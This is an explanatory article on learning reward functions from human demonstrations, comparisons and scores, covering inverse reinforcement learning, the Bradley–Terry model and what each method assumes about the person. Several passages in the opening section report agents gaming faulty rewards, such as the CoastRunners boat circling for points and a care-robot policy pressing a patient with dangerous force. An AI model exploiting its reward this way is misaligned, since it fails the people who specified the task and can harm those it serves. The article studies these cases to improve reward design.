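# Learning rewards from human comparisons and scores, and what these methods assume about the human

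## Rewards, trajectories and three ways a person can inform a learner

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is a number the agent receives at every step, and the designer specifies the task by choosing the rule that produces it, called the reward function. This rule is easy to write for chess, because the game defines winning. Nobody has a ready-made rule for tidying a room or driving a car, and researchers have worked since about 2000 on methods that infer the reward function from people. Some of these methods learn from people who carry out the task, and others from people who watch behaviour and judge it. All of them assume something about how well people perform the task or judge the behaviour.

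### The decision problem

The usual mathematical description of the agent's situation is a Markov decision process, which consists of the states the world can be in, the actions open to the agent, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and the reward function. "Markov" means that the probability of the next state depends only on the current state and action. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions. For each state, it gives either one action or a probability for each possible action. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions that results from following a policy, and a segment is a short piece of a trajectory. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people segments as film clips of one to two seconds.

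The return of a trajectory or segment is the sum of the rewards along it. Many methods give later rewards less weight, by means of a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a reward of 1 at the end of a task. With γ = 0.99, that reward is worth 0.86 to an agent that finishes in 15 steps and 0.84 to one that takes 17, so discounting favors finishing sooner. Discounting also keeps the sum of rewards finite when a task has no end. With γ = 1, the return is the undiscounted sum. An optimal policy has the highest possible expected return ("expected" because chance may affect where an action leads).

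Suppose a robot has to cross a park by one of three routes. Each step on the path has reward −1, each step in a flower bed has reward −5, and rewards are not discounted.

| Route | Path steps | Flower steps | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 0 | −8 |
| B | 4 | 1 | −9 |
| C | 2 | 2 | −12 |

Route A is the longest and also the best. Now suppose that the learner, the program that has to work out the reward, can count the steps of each kind but does not know what they cost. It knows only that

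return = w1 × (path steps) + w2 × (flower steps)

for two fixed numbers w1 and w2. The true values are −1 and −5. The learner has to find them, or at least come close enough to pick the right route.

Research papers often assume that the reward is a weighted sum of things the learner can measure. Burchfiel, Tomasi and Parr (2016), in *Distance Minimization for Reward Learning from Scored Trajectories*, use this form to learn from scores, and *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) uses it for both demonstrations and comparisons. Christiano and colleagues use a neural network instead. Either kind of function is called a reward model when the learner fits it to human feedback and then uses it as the agent's reward.

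### Why rewards are hard to write by hand

The park's designer can make mistakes when writing down the two numbers by hand. A designer who is thinking about speed, for example, might give every step a reward of −1 and forget the flowers. The three returns then become −8, −5 and −4, and the robot takes route C, which goes through two flower beds.

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a similar problem in a boat-racing game called CoastRunners. The game awards points for hitting targets along the course, but none for progress around it. The researchers assumed that a high score would go with finishing the race. Their agent instead found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the track, it scored on average 20 percent more than human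 players. The learning algorithm had worked properly, but the reward was faulty.

Reward functions for more serious tasks than games have similar faults. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, examined 19 publications that train driving agents by reinforcement learning. They could calculate the return of two simple trajectories for nine of the publications: a car that stays parked, and a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Seven of the nine reward functions gave the crash the higher return. (One of the nine came from a racing game, where a crash matters less.) Driving rewards are hard to design partly because they have to combine progress, collisions, the law, fuel, wear and passengers' comfort into a single number, and the people with a stake in the drive may weigh these differently.

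Knox and colleagues also asked the researchers how they had arrived at their rewards. All eight teams that answered had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the trained agent behaved acceptably. This can catch serious faults, but it fits the reward to the situations that the designers happened to test. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) likewise notes that a designer writes a reward that works in the scenarios they pictured, and the agent later encounters others. For example, the park robot's reward has numbers only for path and flowers, so it would not keep the robot out of a pond.

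Language models can now write and revise reward functions, and according to *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) their rewards typically far surpass those that people write. The same study shows that a policy can score highly and still behave wrongly. One of its tests used a simulated humanoid whose benchmark supplies rewards for walking and crawling. Of 67 trained policies, nine earned more than 75 percent of the benchmark's reward, and raters judged all nine unnatural, though there were only two raters and both had co-written the study. The researchers also scripted two movements by hand, hopping while facing backwards and rocking in place, and these earned about as much reward, even though hopping backwards is clearly not walking.

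### Performing, comparing and scoring

Christiano and colleagues note that it is unclear how to write a reward in terms of a robot's sensors for tasks such as scrambling an egg or cleaning a table. Most people could do either task and tell a good attempt from a bad one, so they could still inform a learner in several ways.

A person, called the demonstrator, can perform the task while the learner observes. Inferring a reward function from these demonstrations is called inverse reinforcement learning. In the park, the demonstrator walks route A.

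A person can also watch two segments and say which is better, or that they are equal. This person is a rater, and the statement is a comparison. The 2017 method of Christiano and colleagues learns from comparisons. In the park example, the rater says that A is better than B.

The rater can also watch a single trajectory and give it a numerical score. Burchfiel and colleagues recover the reward weights from such scores by linear regression. A perfect rater in the park gives route B a score of −9.

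These responses give the learner different amounts of information. Someone who demonstrates route A has in effect picked it from every route they could have taken, whereas someone who compares A with B has picked from two. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) illustrates the difference with a robot that has to get past a rug to reach a goal. A comparison between two routes that both reach the goal can show that the rug is worth avoiding, but it gives no information about the goal. A demonstration also rules out rewards under which the goal is bad, because the demonstrator could have stopped elsewhere. This advantage depends on the demonstrator having actually considered the alternatives, which the learner does not observe.

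### Running a model of the person backwards

A walk, a preference and a number are all evidence about the reward, and the learner needs some rule for reading them. That rule is a human-response model: the assumed probability of each human response given the true reward. The model runs from reward to response. The learner has the response and wants the reward, so it runs the model backwards with Bayes' rule:

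P(reward | response) ∝ P(response | reward) × P(reward)

Suppose the park learner considers only two possibilities and thinks them equally likely: either w1 = −1 and w2 = −5, or both are −1 and flowers do not matter. A rater says that A is better than B. A has the higher return on the first possibility (−8 against −9), and B has the higher return on the second (−5 against −8). How the learner's belief changes after this answer depends on how reliable it assumes raters are. If it assumes that they pick the higher return nine times in ten, the answer has probability 0.9 on the first possibility and 0.1 on the second, and its belief in the first rises from 0.5 to 0.9. If it assumes that they are right six times in ten, the belief rises only to 0.6. If it assumes that they are wrong nine times in ten, the belief falls to 0.1.

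Jeon and colleagues propose one general form for such models. The person chooses an option c from a set of options, each of which corresponds to some behaviour of the robot with return r(c), and the probability of the choice is

P(c) = exp(β·r(c)) / Σ exp(β·r(c′))

where the sum runs over all the options c′. The number β is the rationality coefficient. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows the best option becomes all but certain. For a demonstration the options are all possible trajectories, for a comparison the two on show. They fit other signals into the same form, such as pushing a robot away or switching it off.

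Scores fit the formula less easily. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) lists ratings alongside comparisons and demonstrations, and treats the numbers on the scale as the rater's options. But every number then corresponds to the same trajectory, the one the rater has just watched, so the formula alone makes all scores equally likely. A method that learns from scores therefore needs a further assumption about how the number relates to the return. Burchfiel and colleagues assume that the score is the return plus some error.

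The learner cannot avoid making assumptions by inferring the human-response model from the data along with the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone cannot determine both. For any behaviour and any reward function, some way of planning would produce that behaviour from that reward function. A person who always takes route A may dislike trampling flowers and choose well. The same person may instead enjoy it, with w1 = +1 and w2 = +5, and reliably choose the worst route, since route A then returns 8 and the others return 9 and 12. Preferring the simpler explanation does not help, because the two are about equally simple.

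Judgements have the same problem. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) considers raters who pay more attention to some differences than to others and who have default leanings, such as towards whichever option comes first. For any candidate reward, some set of leanings reproduces the observed choices exactly, however many comparisons the learner collects.

In practice, researchers assume that the person is not the flower-trampler who always chooses badly, and this seems harmless. It is harder to say how far a normal person's choices fall short of the best, and in what direction. The optimality assumption in a human-response model specifies this.

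### Whether judging asks less than performing

Does judging behaviour demand less of a person than performing it, and what does it demand instead?

Judging behaviour arguably demands less of a person than demonstrating it. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, point out that a demonstrator has to know roughly how to do the task well, which limits what the learner can pick up. Their research programme assumes that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. If so, people could train agents to do things they cannot do themselves. Christiano and colleagues give the example of robots with many joints and non-human bodies, which a person could hardly steer but could still judge by watching. Burchfiel and colleagues cite sports judges, who need not be good at the sport.

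Leike and colleagues name one exception to this assumption. When the outcome is only a yes or no, checking the answer can be as hard as finding it. They think that also asking for an explanation would usually make the answer easier to check than to find.

The optimality assumption remains even where judging is easier. Traditional inverse reinforcement learning assumes a near-optimal demonstrator, while the method of Burchfiel and colleagues assumes a near-optimal scorer, whose scores approximate the sum of the rewards along the trajectory. In the park, a rater who gives B its −9 has to count the steps and weigh one flower step as exactly five path steps. To say that A is better than B, the rater only needs to know that one flower step is worse than four path steps. Knox and colleagues also consider it difficult for people to score trajectories consistently, but sometimes easy to say which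 of two is better.

Both kinds of rater also have to see what matters. A walker who cuts a corner through one bed takes route B, and a learner that treats the walk as a good demonstration will underestimate how much the flowers matter. The same person, watching films of A and B, may well correctly prefer A. But if the camera angle hides the flower bed, the films show only that A takes eight steps and B takes five, so a sensible rater prefers B.

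*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* has some evidence that this happens with real raters. On simulated robot-arm tasks such as pressing a button, the two raters' judgements of success correlated with the benchmark's scores at 0.78. On tasks in which a robot cares for a patient, the correlation was 0.36. Success on the care tasks can depend on contact force, which is hard to see on video. One policy that scored well at scratching an itch pressed on the patient's arm at one point with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

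## Demonstrations: the person as a near-optimal performer

A person can demonstrate a task instead of judging videos of it. Someone scratching a patient's itch by hand presses gently without having to calculate the force, and a sensor can record that force. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward from such records. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) sets out the classical version of the problem, in which the learner is given the states, the actions and the probability of each next state. This version assumes that the trajectories are observed without error and that the demonstrator follows an optimal policy.

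### Rewards that make the behaviour optimal

Suppose a person in a hurry crosses the park by route B. The learner fixes w1 = −1, so the penalty for a flower step is measured in path steps. The returns of the three routes are then −8 for A, −4 + w2 for B and −2 + 2·w2 for C. If B is the best of the three, it returns at least as much as A, so w2 is at least −4. It also returns at least as much as C, so w2 is at most −2. Any value from −4 to −2 fits the walk, but the true value is −5, which would make A the best route.

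Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out this kind of reasoning for a whole policy instead of a single route. Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, write out the steps. Take a candidate reward for each state and put them in a list r. The value of a state is the return the demonstrator can expect from there onwards, and the list of values v satisfies

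v = r + γPv, so v = (I − γP)⁻¹r

where P holds the probabilities of moving between states under the demonstrator's actions and I is the identity matrix. If the demonstrator's policy is optimal, no other action leads to more valuable states on average. For every alternative action a, with transition probabilities Pₐ, this means that

(P − Pₐ)(I − γP)⁻¹r ≥ 0

in every state. The rewards that satisfy all these inequalities are exactly those that make the policy optimal. The inequalities are linear in r, so a standard linear program can search through the solutions quickly.

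Some solutions are useless, such as a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal, including the demonstrator's. In the park, w1 = w2 = 0 gives all three routes a return of 0. Ng and Russell therefore prefer rewards that maximise the margin between the demonstrator's action and the next best, summed over the states. They also subtract a penalty on the size of the rewards, which favours solutions that are zero in most states. If the penalty is too heavy, the solution is zero in every state.

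Applied to whole routes in the park, the margin rule picks w2 = −3, where B returns −7 and both A and C return −8. But the rule only breaks ties, and the walk gives no evidence for −3 over −2.5.

Zhu and colleagues tested the method on a simulated 16-by-16 grid with an optimal demonstrator. The best policy for the recovered reward agreed with the demonstrator's in 94 percent of the states. Inconsistent demonstrators are harder to learn from. A person who visits several places in turn may go left at a junction the first time and right the next, and Zhu and colleagues warn that the method is then likely to return a reward of zero everywhere. They split such a demonstration where the goal changes and fit a separate reward to each piece, although in their test they specified the split points themselves.

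### Matching the demonstrator without knowing the reward

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that a learner can do as well as the demonstrator without resolving the ambiguity about the reward. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features, as it is in the park. A policy's expected return then depends only on the weights and on the policy's feature expectations, which are the average discounted totals of each feature it collects. Route B's totals are 4 path steps and 1 flower step. Any policy with these totals has the same return as B, whatever the weights are, so a learner that matches the totals does as well as the demonstrator.

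Their algorithm searches for such a policy in rounds:

1. Pick any policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights under which the demonstrator outdoes every policy found so far by the widest margin.
3. If this margin is below a chosen tolerance, stop.
4. Otherwise, compute the best policy for these weights, add it to the collection and return to step 2.

When the search stops, some random mixture of the collected policies comes within the tolerance of the demonstrator's totals, and its true return is equally close to the demonstrator's. Abbeel and Ng proved that the search stops within a number of rounds that grows only slightly faster than the number of features. They also point out that the weights from the last round need not be the true ones.

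This guarantee does not require an optimal demonstrator. Abbeel and Ng describe the expert as "trying (without necessarily succeeding)" to maximise the reward. But a learner that only matches a suboptimal demonstrator is suboptimal too. If it matches route B, it gets B's true return of −9, although −8 was available. To do better than the person, it has to learn a reward accurate enough to prefer A.

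### Allowing for mistakes

A single suboptimal action can rule out the true reward if the learner insists on perfect behaviour, as happened with −5 in the park. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, instead treat each action as evidence of limited reliability. The probability that the demonstrator takes action a in state s is

P(a | s) ∝ exp(α·Q*(s, a))

Here Q*(s, a) is the return that the person could expect from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. Like the rationality coefficient β, α expresses confidence in the demonstrator. The learner multiplies these probabilities over all the observed steps and applies Bayes' rule. Its prior, or starting belief, might favour rewards that are zero almost everywhere, or rewards with a few high values at possible goals.

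The result is a probability for every reward function rather than one chosen function. Ng and Russell's method is a special case. It returns the most probable reward function when the policy is optimal and fully known and the prior favours small rewards in a particular way. If the learner has to act, it does best by following the optimal policy for the average of the reward functions, weighted by their probabilities.

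Ramachandran and Amir assume that the demonstrator does not explore and follows a fixed policy. In simulated tasks with 10 to 1,000 states, their method recovered rewards and policies closer to the truth than Ng and Russell's did. The demonstrators were programs with mild faults. One had stopped learning a little before it reached the optimal policy, and the other planned slightly too few steps ahead.

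Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assign probabilities to whole trajectories instead of single actions. A demonstration's probability grows exponentially with its return:

P(trajectory) = exp(return) / Σ exp(return′)

This is Jeon and colleagues' choice formula for demonstrations, with β = 1. Abbeel and Ng had left open how to choose among the many mixtures of behaviour that can have the same feature totals. Ziebart and colleagues derived the formula by choosing the mixture with the highest entropy, which favours no path over another beyond what the totals require.

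The two models can assign different probabilities to routes even when all routes are equally good. Suppose a junction offers two roads to a destination, and one of them later splits into two. The single-action model gives the undivided road probability 0.5 and the other two routes 0.25 each. The path model gives each of the three routes one third. Ziebart and colleagues object to the single-action model because it may not give the highest probability to the route with the highest reward.

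In the park, the path model no longer excludes the true rewards. With w1 = −1 and w2 = −5, the hurried person's walk has probability

P(B) = e⁻⁹ / (e⁻⁸ + e⁻⁹ + e⁻¹²) = 0.265

while A has probability 0.721 and C 0.013. To fit w2, the learner compares the number of flower steps in the demonstration with the number that the model expects. At w2 = −5 the model expects 0.29, but the walker took one, so the learner makes flower steps less costly until the two numbers agree. They agree at w2 = −3, where B has its highest possible probability of 0.576. Allowing for mistakes has kept −5 in play, but the best estimate is the same as the margin rule's.

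More walks improve the estimate only if the walker's mistakes vary. A walker who chose with these probabilities would take A on about 72 crossings in 100, and the estimate would approach −5. But someone who is always in a hurry takes B every time. If the learner considers only −3 and −5 and starts by treating them as equally likely, one such walk favours −3 by 2.2 to 1, and ten favour it by more than 2,300 to 1. The learner goes wrong faster if it assumes the demonstrator makes fewer mistakes. At β = 5, a single walk favours −3 by 147 to 1.

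Ziebart and colleagues tested their model on more than 100,000 miles of GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. They described each road by features such as its type, speed and number of lanes, and fitted the weights to a fifth of the usable trips. They then predicted the route of each remaining trip from its start and end points. For 53 percent of these trips, the predicted route matched at least 90 percent of the distance driven, compared with about 50 percent for the single-action model and 43 percent for predicting the fastest route.

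This is good evidence that the fitted weights describe how taxi drivers choose roads, but it does not show that a passenger, or the city, would want a car to optimise them. The formula is also exact only when each action has one possible outcome, as is roughly true on a road map. A later version, maximum causal entropy IRL, handles chance outcomes properly. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) called it the most popular formulation of IRL at the time.

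### Four assumptions in one

Calling a demonstrator "near-optimal" makes at least four assumptions: that the demonstrator knows how the world responds to actions, plans well with that knowledge, can carry out the plan, and acts on the reward that the designer wants the learner to have. If any one of these assumptions fails, the result could be the walk along route B.

The walker may be wrong about the park. If they believe that route A takes ten steps, they expect a return of −10 from A and −9 from B, so they choose B even though they mind the flowers exactly as much as they should.

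The person may also know the park but plan badly, perhaps by heading straight for the exit without looking for a way round the flower bed. Armstrong and Mindermann list forgetfulness, limited planning and false beliefs among the ways people systematically fall short of optimal behaviour, and conclude that IRL is of limited use for tasks that people do not find trivial.

Execution fails when the walker means to take A but misses the turn in the dark. Such failures matter more when steering a robot arm with a joystick than when walking, because a person may know exactly how the arm should move but be unable to move it that way.

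Finally, the walker may act optimally but want something other than what the designer wants. Suppose that the hurry doubles this person's penalty for each path step, so that w1 = −2 and w2 = −5. Their returns are −16 for A, −13 for B and −14 for C, so B is their best route. For them, a flower step is as bad as 2.5 path steps, which is well within the range that the learner inferred. The learner's inference about this person is correct, but the designer did not want a robot that is always in a hurry.

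A single β represents none of these cases well. It describes random errors that become rarer the more reward they lose, but a walker with an inaccurate map or a train to catch makes the same choice every time. The remedies also differ, since a better map would help in one case and a better joystick in another, while the person in a hurry needs neither.

### What behaviour leaves undetermined

Even perfect demonstrations leave many rewards possible. If w1 = −1, someone who always takes route A shows only that w2 is −4 or lower, so a flower step might be 4 times as bad as a path step, or 400 times. If w1 is also unknown, the learner cannot rule out that both weights are zero. It also cannot determine their scale, because doubling both weights never changes the best route.

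Oddly, a demonstrator who makes mistakes of the right kind gives away more. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* contains the observation that a constant reward can explain any optimal behaviour, but not behaviour that follows the maximum-entropy model. In the park, the zero reward predicts that people take each route a third of the time. A learner that observes the frequencies 0.721, 0.265 and 0.013 can do more than reject this. If it knows that β = 1, the logarithm of the ratio between two frequencies is the difference between the two returns:

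- A returns 1 more than B, so 4·w1 − w2 = 1.
- B returns 3 more than C, so 2·w1 − w2 = 3.

The solution is w1 = −1 and w2 = −5, the true rewards. But the calculation depends on the assumed β. With β = 2, the same frequencies would give −0.5 and −2.5. The calculation also assumes that the frequencies reflect random error, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that this kind of assumption cannot be derived from behaviour.

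Their term for whatever turns a person's reward into behaviour, biases included, is a planner. The flower-trampler who always chooses badly is one explanation that behaviour cannot rule out, and there are stranger ones. For someone who always walks B, these two fit perfectly:

- The person has zero reward everywhere and a planner that produces route B regardless of reward.
- The person gets a reward of 1 for each step along B and nothing for other steps, and always takes the step with the highest immediate reward.

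A preference for simple explanations favours these two. Each takes little more to describe than the walk itself, while a realistic account has to specify both what the person wants and how they fall short of it. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. This length depends on the programming language, and one could contrive a language in which the realistic account is the shortest. They argue, without a full proof, that no reasonable language works this way.

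An agent that acts on what it infers could go seriously wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier result about corrupted rewards to show that, if the agent knows nothing about the person's planner, then whatever policy it adopts, its loss will be at least half the largest possible under some reward function compatible with everything it has observed.

This is a worst case. It assumes complete ignorance about how people plan, and nobody builds a learner on that assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that IRL can work well on well-specified problems. They also see some hope of supplying the assumptions it needs, because people often agree about when someone else is being irrational. That agreement suggests that people share assumptions that a designer could try to write down.

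### More tasks and explicit biases

Observing the person in more than one task can reduce the ambiguity. According to Armstrong and Mindermann, Amin and Singh showed that a learner that observes optimal behaviour under every possible set of dynamics can remove all of it except the harmless freedom to rescale the reward or add a constant. A learner that can choose the tasks needs far fewer. In the park, the walker who always takes A has shown that w2 is −4 or lower. If the learner adds a detour that lengthens route A to ten steps, a walker with the true weights switches to B, because −9 is better than −10. That switch shows that w2 is at least −6, and further detours can narrow the range.

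The method works because it assumes the walker is optimal in every task. If the person in a hurry were given the same detours, the learner would arrive at −2.5 just as smoothly. If a person's mistakes depended on the task, the learner could arrive at any value. Choosing tasks well therefore resolves the ambiguity that remains with a perfect demonstrator, but not the one that Armstrong and Mindermann identified.

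Evans and colleagues, whose work Armstrong and Mindermann describe, have tried to model the mistakes by inferring a person's preferences together with particular biases, such as planning too few steps ahead or overweighting immediate rewards. A walker with the second bias might set out on route A but give in to the shortcut on reaching the flower bed. If the same walker chooses a different park whenever they can decide in advance, a learner with the right model could recognise the shortcut as a lapse. A learner that assumes random error would conclude, after enough lapses, that the walker does not mind the flowers much.

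Restricting the possible planners in advance avoids the impossibility result. This is reasonable where psychologists have good evidence for a bias. However, the designer has to know which biases to include, and a person with a bias missing from the list will still mislead the learner.

### Demonstrators who are still learning

Ramachandran and Amir's requirement that the demonstrator's policy stay the same is often not met, because people improve with practice. *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (Giles and Chan, 2020) studies what happens when the reward-learning algorithm takes this improvement into account.

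A person chooses between two buttons. One gives an apple and the other a banana, but the outcomes sometimes swap. If they swap half the time, the buttons do the same thing, and an experienced person's choice reveals nothing about which fruit they prefer. A beginner does not know this, so their response to an outcome can reveal their preference. After pressing a button and getting a banana, a beginner who prefers bananas tends to press it again, while one who prefers apples tends to try the other.

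In a 5-by-5 grid, Giles and Chan gave the inferring program 25 candidate rewards, so the true one started with a probability of 4 percent. When the demonstrator was learning but the program assumed a fixed policy, that probability was barely above 4 percent after 181 demonstrations. Errors about the details of the learning process mattered less. For one typical demonstrator, the true reward's probability reached at least 20 percent under most of the learning rules the program might assume. Learning was not always an advantage, since a fixed demonstrator with a high β was more informative than a learning one. All the demonstrators were simulated, so the experiment does not show how closely real people's learning resembles any of these rules.

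Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* that what a learner can be certain of in such cases depends on how the demonstrator improves.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues first consider a "no-regret" demonstrator, whose average loss per step, relative to the best behaviour, shrinks to zero. This weak assumption allows any kind of mistake, as long as mistakes eventually become rare or cause little loss. The learner can then simply predict that the best action in each state is the one the demonstrator last took there. The researchers proved that the total loss from following these predictions exceeds the demonstrator's by at most a fixed amount.

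They also proved that no method is guaranteed to recover the reward function of such a demonstrator. The proof uses someone who takes the same action every time. That person may value this action above all others or value all actions equally, and nothing the learner observes can distinguish the two. This limits a robot that has to work somewhere new. A learner that has watched someone take route A for a year can infer that no route is better than A, but if repairs lengthen A to ten steps, it cannot tell whether the robot should switch to B.

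The positive result about rewards concerns a demonstrator who never stops making mistakes. This person always chooses by the exponential formula, using their current estimate of the rewards, and the estimate approaches the truth. The learner counts how often the person has taken each action and infers the rewards from the logarithms of the frequencies, as in the park calculation above. An action that the person almost never takes, like route C, slows the learner down. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved a bound on the learner's error, which on average shrinks to zero if the demonstrator learns fast enough and no action becomes too rare. They conjecture that some method can also predict this demonstrator's choice probabilities accurately, but have not proved it.

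For this to work, the learner must know β and the person's errors must follow the formula. Abdel Sadek and colleagues themselves doubt that people fit it, because a person would need to know the exact value of every action to make mistakes in the right proportions.

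## Comparisons: the method of Christiano et al.

If a person walks route B because they overestimate the length of route A, their choice misleads a learner that watches them. The learner could instead show them films of both routes and ask which is better. By 2014, several researchers had tried asking this kind of question on small problems. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues used it to train neural networks to play Atari games and control simulated robots.

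### Learning from preferences before 2017

Swarms of small robots were an early reason to learn from preferences. A designer knows what the swarm as a whole should do but not what each robot must do to achieve it, and so can neither write a reward for the individual robot nor demonstrate its behaviour. In *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2011), the robot demonstrates a policy and an expert ranks the result against earlier attempts. A program then fits an estimate of the return to the rankings and searches for a policy that should do better. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag tested the method on a robot looking for a target in a maze and on two robots that had to synchronise their movements.

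In *APRIL* (2012) the same researchers reduced the number of rankings by choosing more carefully what to show. The expert compares each new trajectory with the best one so far. To pick the new one, the program estimates how good the better of the two would be, averaged over all the feature weights that agree with the expert's earlier answers. After about 15 rankings, it caught up with inverse reinforcement learning, which had started from an expert's trajectory, on two simulated problems: driving an underpowered car up a hill, and dosing a cancer drug that shrinks a tumour but is toxic. The expert in these tests was a program that ranked behaviours by a fixed rule, such as preferring the car that reaches the top soonest.

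Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli (2012), in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, gave the expert less to watch. Their expert sees two runs, usually of 10 steps, that start in the same state, and picks the one more like a target behaviour. The model assumes the expert makes more mistakes when the two runs are about equally far from the target. In a test on a version of the hill-climbing problem, where the expert was also a program, 50 questions chosen for their expected effect on the learner's beliefs worked as well as more than 500 random ones.

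In *Programming by Feedback*, Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues (2014) studied raters' mistakes by simulating users of varying competence and varying how competent the learner assumed them to be. When the learner underestimated the users' competence, the users made more mistakes, because it learned less from each answer and kept showing them poor behaviours that were hard to tell apart.

Christiano and colleagues extended learning from comparisons to robots with dozens of degrees of freedom (independent ways to move) and to games that the agent sees only as pixels. A weighted sum of a few features could not describe these tasks, so they used neural networks for both the policy and the reward model. Their clips start wherever the agent happens to be, so the method does not need a simulator that can return to a chosen state. Akrour and colleagues had asked about whole trajectories. By asking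 about clips of one to two seconds instead, Christiano and colleagues collected about a hundred times as many comparisons in less than ten times the human time. Their raters were real people, most of them contractors who did not know how the algorithm worked.

### Three processes at once

An Atari agent may need thousands of hours of play, far more than anyone could watch. The reward model therefore stands in for the rater most of the time. Three processes keep it and the agent up to date:

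1. The agent acts in its environment, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts its policy to increase the return under the current reward model.
2. A program picks pairs of segments from the agent's recent behaviour and sends them to a rater.
3. Another program refits the reward model to the comparisons collected so far.

The processes run asynchronously, so the agent keeps learning while the rater thinks, and the reward changes as the agent learns. Christiano and colleagues therefore chose policy gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly and had handled changing rewards in earlier work.

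The rater sees two clips side by side and has four possible answers: the left one is better, the right one is better, they are equal, or "can't tell". The program discards "can't tell" answers and stores the rest. In the robot tasks, a quarter of the comparisons came from the random movements of an untrained policy. After that, requests for comparisons gradually became less frequent but continued throughout the agent's training.

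Each task came with a short written description of the goal. For Hopper, a one-legged robot, the first priority was moving to the right, and height was the tiebreaker. Raters of Atari games first played the game for five minutes, because short clips often do not make its aim clear. Their instructions were to choose the clip "in which better things happen" and to ignore how the agent had got into its situation. Raters needed some understanding of the task, but they did not need to play well or have their own opinion about what a robot should do.

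### From comparisons to rewards

The reward model has to turn these answers into numbers. It does so with a human-response model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write R₁ and R₂ for the returns of the two segments under the reward model, without discounting. The Bradley–Terry model gives the probability that the rater prefers the first segment as

P(1 over 2) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

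The log-odds of this preference, log(P / (1 − P)), equal R₁ − R₂. Similarly, the difference between two chess players' Elo ratings predicts how often one beats the other. The formula is also the choice rule of Jeon and colleagues with two options and β = 1. Fixing β at 1 does not restrict the model much, because a rater with β = 2 gives the same answers as one with β = 1 and rewards twice as large.

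With the true weights w1 = −1 and w2 = −5, the park routes return −8, −9 and −12. The model then predicts these answers from a rater who watches films of whole routes:

| Preference | Difference in return | Probability | With 10% random answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | 0.731 | 0.708 |
| B over C | 3 | 0.953 | 0.907 |
| A over C | 4 | 0.982 | 0.934 |

The last column corrects each probability p to 0.9p + 0.05, because Christiano and colleagues assume that the rater answers at random 10 percent of the time.

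This correction matters most for easy questions. In the plain model, the probability of a mistake approaches zero as the difference in return grows. Real raters sometimes press the wrong key even when one robot is walking and the other has fallen over. If they do so once in 20 answers, the odds are 19 to 1, and fitting the plain model gives a difference in return of only 2.9, however large the true difference is. With the correction, the reward model can assign the two clips very different returns despite a few wrong answers.

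To fit the reward model, the program minimises the cross-entropy loss, which penalises it for giving a low probability to the answers that the rater actually gave:

loss = −Σ [μ₁ log P(1 over 2) + μ₂ log P(2 over 1)]

The sum runs over all stored comparisons. If the rater prefers the first segment, μ₁ is 1 and μ₂ is 0. If the rater prefers the second, the values are swapped. For a tie, both are one half, and the loss is lowest when the two returns are equal. A tie between A and B would move w2 towards −4, where both routes have a return of −8.

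### The walker as a rater

Suppose the person who walked route B now watches the films and says A is better than B and B is better than C. The learner again fixes w1 = −1. The first answer means −8 is more than −4 + w2, so w2 is below −4. The second means −4 + w2 is more than −2 + 2·w2, so w2 is below −2, which the first answer already implies. The comparisons therefore allow the true value of −5, which the walk had excluded by putting w2 between −4 and −2.

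Whether the person would answer this way depends on why they took route B. Someone who thought A took ten steps can see in the film that it takes eight. Someone who missed the turn in the dark, or did not plan far enough ahead to find A, no longer has to spot the turn or plan the route, because both routes are on the screen. But the person in a hurry, whose own weights are −2 and −5, would prefer B to C and C to A. The first preference puts w2 below −2 and the second puts it above −3. The learner would get closer to this person's ratio of 2.5 but still not learn the designer's ratio of 5. Comparisons remove some causes of the original error, but the rater still has to want what the designer wants, or at least judge by the designer's instructions.

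Even correct answers do not say how far below −4 the weight is. The plain Bradley–Terry model gives these losses for the two correct comparisons:

| w2 | P(A over B) | P(B over C) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.269 | 0.731 | 1.63 |
| −5 | 0.731 | 0.953 | 0.36 |
| −7 | 0.953 | 0.993 | 0.06 |

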